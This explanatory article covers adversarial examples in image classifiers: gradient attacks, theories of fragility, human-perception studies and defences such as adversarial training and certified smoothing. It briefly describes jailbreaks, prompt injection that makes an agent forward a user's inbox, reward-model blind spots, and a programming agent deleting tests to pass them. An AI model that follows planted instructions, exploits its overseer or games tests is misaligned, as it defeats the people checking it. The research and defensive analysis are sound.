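# Adversarial fragility of neural networks, and whether it makes AI systems safer or more dangerous

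## What adversarial fragility is and what is in dispute

Adversarial fragility is the tendency of neural networks to fail on inputs designed to make them fail, even when they do very well on ordinary inputs. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested GoogLeNet, a network that had won the 2014 ImageNet contest in recognising photographs. GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but it labelled a copy a gibbon after they shifted the copy's pixel values by an amount too small for anyone to notice. Its confidence in the gibbon label was 99.3%, according to *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog digest of the early papers. That was higher than its confidence in the panda label, according to The Next Web's *What is adversarial machine learning?* (2020).

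The change to the panda picture was too small to alter its 8-bit version, as KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains; it existed only in the more precise numbers fed into the network. Other adversarial images can survive a real camera. OpenAI's 2017 post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* describes some that still worked after someone printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone. In one of them, a classifier labelled a washer as a safe.

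Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a year before the panda example. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled one whole set of altered pictures "ostrich", though to a person they looked just like the originals. The set included a yellow school bus, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. In his slides *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, the security researcher Carlini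 (2018) credits the phenomenon both to them and to B. Biggio and colleagues, who published on "evasion attacks" the same year. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it again, using a panda.

### Average performance and the worst case

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of pixel values, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. A language model does a similar calculation on text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to build a reply.

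Training adjusts a network's weights θ in small steps to reduce its average loss over a large collection of examples. The loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct answer is y. For a language model in its first and longest phase of training, y is the word that came next in the original text. Developers then test the network on examples they have held back and report its accuracy, which is also an average.

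An average leaves room for disasters, so long as they are rare among the examples. An attacker does not draw examples at random. Starting from x, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that makes the loss as large as possible, subject to some limit on the alteration:

maximise J(θ, x′, y), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε, or perturbation budget, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. A value of ε is meaningful only with a stated measure of size. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses the max norm, which caps the change to any single pixel. The panda's budget was 0.007 by that measure. Szegedy and colleagues instead measured the typical change per pixel.

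Ordinary training and testing hardly address this maximum. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to developers training and testing systems "pointwise using specific cases", which reveals little about the cases in between. Even small images allow a great many such cases. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a long-used research dataset, has 784 pixels. An attacker who may only raise or lower each pixel by one fixed step can turn a single digit into 2^784 different pictures, a number 237 digits long. OpenAI's researchers point out that resisting attack requires good outputs for every possible input, while models work well on only a small share of them.

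Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random and worst-case changes to a network's input. They trained a small network on half of MNIST's training images, and it misclassified 2% of the test images. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 (on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1), it misclassified 2.2%. When they instead added changes of about the same size, computed to fool that network, it misclassified all of them. The 100% error rate was guaranteed because they searched until each image was misclassified; the finding is that such small changes were enough. In another trial, they added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still have no resistance to small changes designed to fool it, so tests with random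 noise are poor evidence of security.

Researchers measure the worst case with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a network still gets right when an attacker may alter them within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s. It got 98.4% right, but with a max-norm budget of 0.25 its robust accuracy was 1%. That budget allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible, but they report that people can still read the altered digits easily. The model was simple enough for them to calculate the most damaging change exactly. Researchers usually can't do this for a deep network, so the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

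### From pictures to language models

Attackers don't have to limit themselves to small, invisible changes, though such changes make the problem easy to state. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as the detector misses it. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment in which brightly coloured stickers, visible to anyone at the roadside, led a network to read a stop sign as a 45mph speed limit. A broader definition has therefore become common, in which an adversarial example is an input chosen on purpose to make a neural network give a wrong or forbidden output, whether or not it resembles anything else. The panda and the stickered sign both fit this definition. Because the attempt may fail, it makes sense to speak of a network's error rate on adversarial examples.

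Attacks on language models fit this definition, though the attacker types words and seldom has to stay within a budget. Companies that release language models train them to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training, and add other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may give the same steps when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play.

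A prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the user plants in material an AI agent reads, and that the agent then follows against the user's wishes. An agent here is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or an email account. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, calls this case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include tricks that users type themselves.

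The terms "misuse" and "misalignment" describe where the harm comes from. Misuse is when people use an AI system to do harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write fake letters from a bank. Misalignment is when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as when a programming agent trained to make software pass its tests learns to delete the tests. A jailbreak is usually a means to misuse, and it can succeed on a model whose developers got everything else right. Prompt injection does not fit neatly into either category from the victim's point of view, because the user is honest and the agent may be doing just what its training rewarded, which is following instructions.

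### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the network's design and weights, and can calculate directly which change to an input will do the most damage. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has most of this knowledge. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user does. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the design but not the weights. The white-box assumption is generous to the attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. For the same reason, they classify adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat, as white-box.

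Keeping a network's weights secret gives only limited protection. OpenAI's researchers describe an attack in which the attacker sends the target chosen inputs, records its answers, and trains a substitute network to imitate them. The attacker then uses full knowledge of the substitute to compute adversarial examples, which very often fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues found the first signs of this. They computed adversarial digits for one network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and tested them on a second network trained on entirely different images. The second network misread 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for digits altered by random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement it misread only 5.9%, so the examples did transfer, but far from automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be possible in practice to defend systems that stay unreleased and allow only a limited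 number of queries.

### Who exploits whose weakness

Everyone in this debate accepts that the attacks exist, but they disagree about how the attacks affect the risk from AI. Much of the disagreement depends on who is attacking and what the target is.

In the most familiar case, an outsider attacks a deployed model, for example by jailbreaking a chatbot or planting instructions where an agent will read them. Seen this way, fragility gives attackers some control over AI systems, and that control is more valuable when the system is more capable. *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a 2025 opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh, presents this as the immediate danger and dismisses "super-intelligent robots" as a distraction.

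An AI can also attack the network that supervises it. Developers cannot read everything a large model produces, so they use overseer networks to score, train or check other AI systems. One kind, the reward model, scores each output, and training then pushes the other model towards outputs that score well. If the overseer has blind spots like the panda classifier's, supervision fails because outputs that no person would approve can still pass. Training can find these outputs without any plan or ill will on the model's part, because it searches for high scores and queries the overseer repeatedly.

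People might also attack a hostile AI. A system that had turned against its developers would presumably still be a neural network with a neural network's weaknesses, so some argue that brittleness gives people some power over AI. They might jailbreak the system into revealing what it has done, or blind its cameras with the right pattern of paint. How well such attacks would work depends a good deal on whether people still have a copy of the system's weights.

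Two other claims treat fragility as evidence about the systems themselves, regardless of who attacks them. One is that brittle systems are too weak to do serious harm, since a machine that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is unlikely to outwit people. The other is that brittleness shows models have learned the wrong thing. Goodfellow and colleagues argued this from the start, writing that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared what such classifiers had built to a Potemkin village, because it works on ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones. They were discussing image labels, and it is still a question whether the same inference holds for a chatbot's refusals and the values those refusals seem to express.

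Some of these optimistic and pessimistic claims rest on the same assumption. The hope of stopping a hostile AI by exploiting its weaknesses and the fear of models slipping past their overseers both depend on fragility lasting into much more capable systems, so a general cure would remove both. The view that brittle systems are harmless depends on capability and robustness rising together, or at least on no system becoming very capable while it is still easy to break. Go programs that beat the best human players are an obvious test of this view.

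## Why small changes to an input fool a neural network

Whether fragility will last into much more capable systems depends on what causes it, and researchers still disagree about the cause. There is far less dispute about how to produce the failures. An attacker who starts from a picture x with the correct label c needs a change δ that meets two conditions, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set out in this form:

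the most probable label for x + δ is not c, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Attackers cannot easily search for such a change directly, because the label either flips or stays the same, and a step that leaves it unchanged does not show them what to try next. The loss J rises smoothly as the probability of the correct label falls, so they can use it to guide each step. They increase the loss and check whether the label has flipped.

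### Using the gradient

To adjust a network's weights, training software calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of them. The same calculation can show how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The resulting list of numbers, one per pixel value, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. Goodfellow and colleagues based a one-step attack on it, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

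δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attack raises each pixel value by ε if raising it would increase the loss, and lowers it by ε if lowering it would. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture this way, with a single gradient calculation. With ε set to 0.25, the method made one small neural network misread 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single step is ideal only if the gradient stays the same all the way from x to x + δ. In a deep network it changes along the way, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD:

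xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here η is the size of a step. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 steps, each a tenth of ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

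### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case to calculate is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "panda" and a negative total means "gibbon". A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

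Changing one value moves the score by only 0.00004. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that all of them push the score the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n such terms is √n times the size of one term, so the score moves by about

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

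In logistic regression, a score of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of "panda". The aligned change lowers the score to −2.9 and the probability to 5%, while the random change leaves the probability at 95%. Random noise would have to change each value by about 388 steps to have the same typical effect as the aligned change, which is more than the 255 steps from black to white.

The effect on the score depends heavily on the number of pixel values. With the same weights and budget, an aligned change to a 784-pixel MNIST digit moves the score by only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general change in the score as εmn, where ε is the budget, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. With a fixed budget, the change grows in proportion to n as pictures get larger.

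### Why random noise misses the weakness

Deep networks are not linear, but Szegedy and colleagues found a similar gap between the effects of aimed and random changes in tests on digits. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Small attacks fooled the networks on most images. For each of these images, the researchers measured the length of the attack (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes), then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long. Most of the images kept their correct label throughout, even when the noise made it hard for a person to make out an aeroplane in the picture.

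One explanation uses a geometric model in which each of two classes is a solid ball of radius 1, in a space with one dimension for each input value. The centres of the balls are only 0.1 apart, and the classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them. In three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost entirely and the classifier would be little better than guessing. In a very high-dimensional ball, however, nearly all the volume lies close to any flat slice through the centre. Almost every point is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. The classifier is almost always right, but a small change to almost any point can move it across the boundary and cause it to be misclassified.

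Sutton and colleagues prove bounds on how often targeted and random changes to an input alter a classifier's answer. For points spread evenly through balls with 196,608 dimensions, the number of values in a 256 by 256 colour picture, a push of length 0.1 in the right direction changes the classification of virtually every point, while a random push of length 2.5 changes it for at most about two in a billion. The random push is spread over all the dimensions, so it typically moves the point only about 0.006 in the one direction that matters.

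Adding random noise during training does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. These networks misread 86.2% and 90.4% of gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. When Sutton and colleagues trained on large random changes, resistance improved little and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell sharply.

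### Competing explanations

Deep networks can behave in much more complicated ways than a linear classifier, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are vulnerable to the attack described above because, close to any given input, they behave much like one. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Early writers had instead blamed overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

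This explanation correctly predicts that a crude one-step attack works and that simple linear models are vulnerable too. It also predicts that more strongly nonlinear models resist better, which Goodfellow and colleagues report for one older type, the radial basis function network. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that PGD does better than the one-step attack, which it would not if local linearity were the whole explanation. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* that nearly every classifier, including the best one possible, does worse against aimed changes than against random ones, so the existence of this gap can't explain why neural networks do so much worse than they need to.

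**Patterns that people don't use.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

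E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E means the average over all the data. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps identify the class of an input, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ilyas gave Communications of the ACM the example of a dog's floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, and contrasted it with a faint pattern that also indicates the class but is easy to erase or replace. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds of feature.

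Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain real information about the wrong label. They gave each class of CIFAR-10 training images a new label by a fixed rule, so that dogs were labelled "cat", cats "bird", and so on. They then altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it the new label. To a person, every picture in the new collection looks like an unaltered original with the wrong label. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

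A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reports that the new network got 44% of the test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%. If the alterations were meaningless glitches in the first network, the new one could only have learned the visible pattern, that things with floppy ears are cats, and would have got nearly every test picture wrong. Only the alterations could have taught it the correct classes, so they must have contained patterns that really do go with cats in ordinary photographs.

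This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns. If those patterns were removed from the data, ordinary training should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the training images from the features used by a network that had been through adversarial training (training on attacks found against it), and they report good robust accuracy. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a max-norm budget of 8/255 and got a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training itself. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

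Crawford and colleagues also show that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial example changed the copies' outputs too. When it did not, they concluded that the attack had exploited a quirk of one network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. Attacks of this kind made up a sizable share of the successful ones when only small changes to the input were allowed. When larger changes were allowed, successful attacks mostly used features of the data.

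The two types also behave differently under the random crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the examples that Crawford and colleagues built not to transfer to the copies went back to the correct label. This limits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it, because they had allowed for other causes in a footnote.

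Gao and colleagues attribute this fragility to the network, which uses too little of the evidence, rather than to the data. They consider d random points in a space of d dimensions, each with its own label. Any two of these points lie roughly √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest known point can tolerate any change shorter than about half that distance. They prove that an attacker can flip the output of a simple neural network trained on the same points with a change whose length doesn't grow with d. For 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the nearest-point classifier tolerates a change of about 39, while the attack in their proof typically needs a change of about 2. In general, the network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible.

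The proof also shows why the network is fragile. Each point differs from the others in many ways, but the network can tell it apart using only the small part that the others don't share, which lies along a single direction. An attacker needs to cancel only that part. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. It implies that cleaning the data will not remove the fragility, which fits the 2.0% result, and that a robust network would have to base its answer on much more of the input. They report that their theory closely matches the behavior of trained networks, including networks for ImageNet, but the theorem is about random points, not photographs.

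**High-dimensional geometry.** The two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues is one of several explanations that attribute adversarial examples to the large number of input values. According to the strongest versions, any classifier with a nonzero error rate has adversarial examples that no training method will remove. Salvatore and colleagues also attribute them to high dimension but think that earlier work looked at the wrong dimension. They measure a quantity that varies from network to network, unlike the number of pixels, which is fixed.

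### The perceptual-manifold study

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible pictures a network would confidently call, say, a cat. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

PM = {x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

This is the set of all pictures, each with D pixel values between 0 and 1, to which the network gives label c with a probability above 90%. Nobody can list the whole set, so researchers sample it. Each sample starts as random noise. The software takes repeated gradient steps to raise the probability of label c (for example, "cat"), clips any pixel value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and stops once the probability passes 90%.

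They estimate the dimension of the set from these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along D independent directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and D if they vary equally in every direction. The second measure estimates how many independent directions one could move in without leaving the set, by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It underestimates this number unless the sample is enormous, so the authors treat it as a lower bound for networks.

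For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the participation ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it is about 10. On the neighbour measure, the network scores at least 500 and the photographs about 20. The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the paper concludes that the network confidently classifies exponentially more pictures as cats than people would, and calls this exponential misalignment.

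The result also holds for larger pictures and other ways of training. A standard ImageNet network has a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, has a ratio above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a caption of random letters. Nearly all the samples look like static to a person.

A set that extends in almost every direction will pass close to almost any picture, including photographs of other things. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d with typical radius R, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random picture to its edge is approximately

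(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and each contributes 1/6 on average. The second covers how far the picture lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The estimated total is about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. For comparison, the squared distance between two random pictures is 512.

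This leads to the predictions that networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional manifolds and that random pictures should lie further from those manifolds. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with widely varying robust accuracy. The squared distance from noise to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times the figure for photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

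The study does not prove that high dimension causes fragility. It found a correlation across networks, and the training that made some of them robust may have lowered the dimension as a side effect. A direct test would use networks trained to have lower dimension, and the study included none. One network reached a robust accuracy of 43% while its manifolds still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a good deal of robustness is possible at very high dimension. The causal argument covers only ellipsoids, and even there it does not explain a standard attack, because a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of about 3, well below 50.

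The sampling method makes the correlation harder to interpret. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops almost immediately, while the samples are still nearly pure noise, which has a participation ratio close to the maximum. The network does label those pictures confidently, but the measured dimension is then partly another measure of how little change is needed to get a confident label. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe a collection of photographs. People would also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with faint noise added in any direction, so the full set of pictures they would call cats must have many more than 20 dimensions in the strict sense.

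### Do the same changes affect people?

If adversarial changes contain real information about the wrong label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, they might influence people as well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, and the viewer had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes were visible, shifting pixel values by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale in the main test. As a control, the researchers added the same pattern of changes upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but removes nearly all of its effect on networks.

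People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and size in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (Cohen's d = 0.66, conventionally a medium effect). Because simple loss of detail might explain some of these mistakes, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people a picture that matched neither label, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. The changes in this test were slightly larger, at 40 steps. People picked the attack's target label more often than chance.

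Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, each altered towards a different wrong class. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Averaged over all sizes of change, people chose the copy altered towards "cat" about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of 2 steps, they made the predicted choice 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect (d = 0.18). A neural network that had not been used to design the changes made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

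So the changes have some meaning for people, which counts against the idea that they are all quirks of one network's weights. But their influence on people is tiny by comparison, and it appears only when the main content of the picture doesn't determine the answer. When people had to say what was in an altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the same experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) takes the result as a warning that AI might one day manipulate people with carefully targeted images, sound and text. That warning goes well beyond the measured effect, a two-point shift in which omelette picture people said looked more like a cat.

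Earlier studies disagreed about more obviously artificial images, such as patterns that look like television static but that networks label as objects. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict how networks would label these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the labels offered.

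None of these experiments measures how robust human vision is in the worst case. Attacks on a network use its gradient, and nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain. People have therefore faced only attacks designed for other systems, the equivalent of a black-box transfer attack. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with time to look may be fundamentally more robust than networks, perhaps because of the brain's many feedback connections. They also say people may be just as vulnerable, but to images no one yet knows how to make.

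## Whether defences and greater ability remove the weakness

Researchers have tried to remove this weakness for more than a decade, and their results bear on three claims about its future. The most optimistic claim is that systems will stop being easy to fool simply by becoming more capable. A more cautious claim is that greater ability helps only if developers also spend heavily on defence. The most pessimistic claim is that performance under attack will always lag far behind ordinary performance, whatever developers do.

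### Adversarial training

The most successful defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. Instead of reducing the average loss on the training pictures as they are, it reduces the average loss after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The software alternates between the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum, which is the developer's. For each batch of training pictures, it holds the weights fixed and uses PGD to find damaging changes. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a max-norm budget of 8/255. They estimate that each training step then takes nine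 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The network learns to resist the changes PGD finds, but PGD may miss the worst change, and the network is not guaranteed to resist changes that PGD misses.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack on it. Its best-known table uses CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. An ordinary network there has a robust accuracy of zero, and an adversarially trained network presented in 2018 has 44.04%. The best entry from October 2020 reaches 65.87%. The leader as of April 2026, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, reaches 73.71%, with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) of 93.68%.

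Progress has therefore slowed, with about 22 points gained by late 2020 and 8 since. The best network still gets more than a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, compared with about 6% without an attack, even though no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%. These scores apply only to changes within the stated budget, so they don't show how a network would cope with a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

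### Defences that only looked strong

Many other defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker while leaving the adversarial examples in place. One way to do this is to round the pixel values before they enter the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow, but a slightly larger change may still flip the label. Another way is to randomly transform every picture, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time.

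An adaptive attack can get round both. Against rounding, the attacker runs the picture through the real defence to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the picture unchanged. Against random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

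Defences have kept turning out to be weaker than they first appeared. Four entries on RobustBench have a clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but a robust accuracy below 1.5%, although researchers published all four as ways to improve robustness. The problem is milder near the top of the table. MeanSparse, a 2024 entry, scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack that uses the 2018 method for blocked gradients lowers its score to 73.10%. According to the RobustBench project page, defences with random steps or an internal optimisation loop often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. A later test of twelve defences for language models, described in the next section, had a similar outcome.

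### Certified defences

A failed attack is weak evidence of security, because a better attack may succeed. A certified defence proves that no change within the budget can alter the label of a given input. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019 and which works with any classifier. To label a picture, the software makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label.

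Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. An attacker who adds a change δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much. The label loses the most votes when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and even then its share is at least

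Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The label therefore keeps its majority for every change with

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the result. This holds for any attack, including those not yet invented. The software can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. For example, if 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence.

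Adding noise in training did little to protect the networks described in the previous section. Smoothing's guarantee comes from the vote held each time the classifier labels a picture, so each answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. The guarantee is also small by the standards of RobustBench. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 1.74. Certifying a change of that length with p at 99% would require a σ of about 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white, and that much noise would leave little of the picture visible.

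RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes one certified network, which uses a method other than smoothing. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too, though by much less. This is to be expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features carry real information about the label, because a network that learns to ignore those features has less evidence to use.

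*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points on ImageNet with a 4/255 budget. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure for the same one was available. Without those comparisons, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the other two barely change.

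These averages include many early networks, so they overstate how much accuracy is lost with the best current methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%. The best ordinary network of any design reaches 99.5%, but part of the difference comes from its design. The loss is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust networks are on average 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, which would rule them out for many practical uses.

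### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether researchers could close the gap in robust accuracy simply by training larger networks on more pictures. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the number of weights N and the number of training pictures D. For pictures of perfect quality, it is

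L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data, and the researchers estimate that it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formula showed that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures, and correcting this helped produce the current RobustBench leader.

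To find out why robust accuracy would level off below 100%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. They got about 64% right on average, roughly 25% worse than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the other altered test pictures correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to where the formula levels off. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures the network got wrong no longer showed a recognisable example of their original class. For 39% of those, most of the labellers chose the same wrong label as the network. With all 727 removed, the network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

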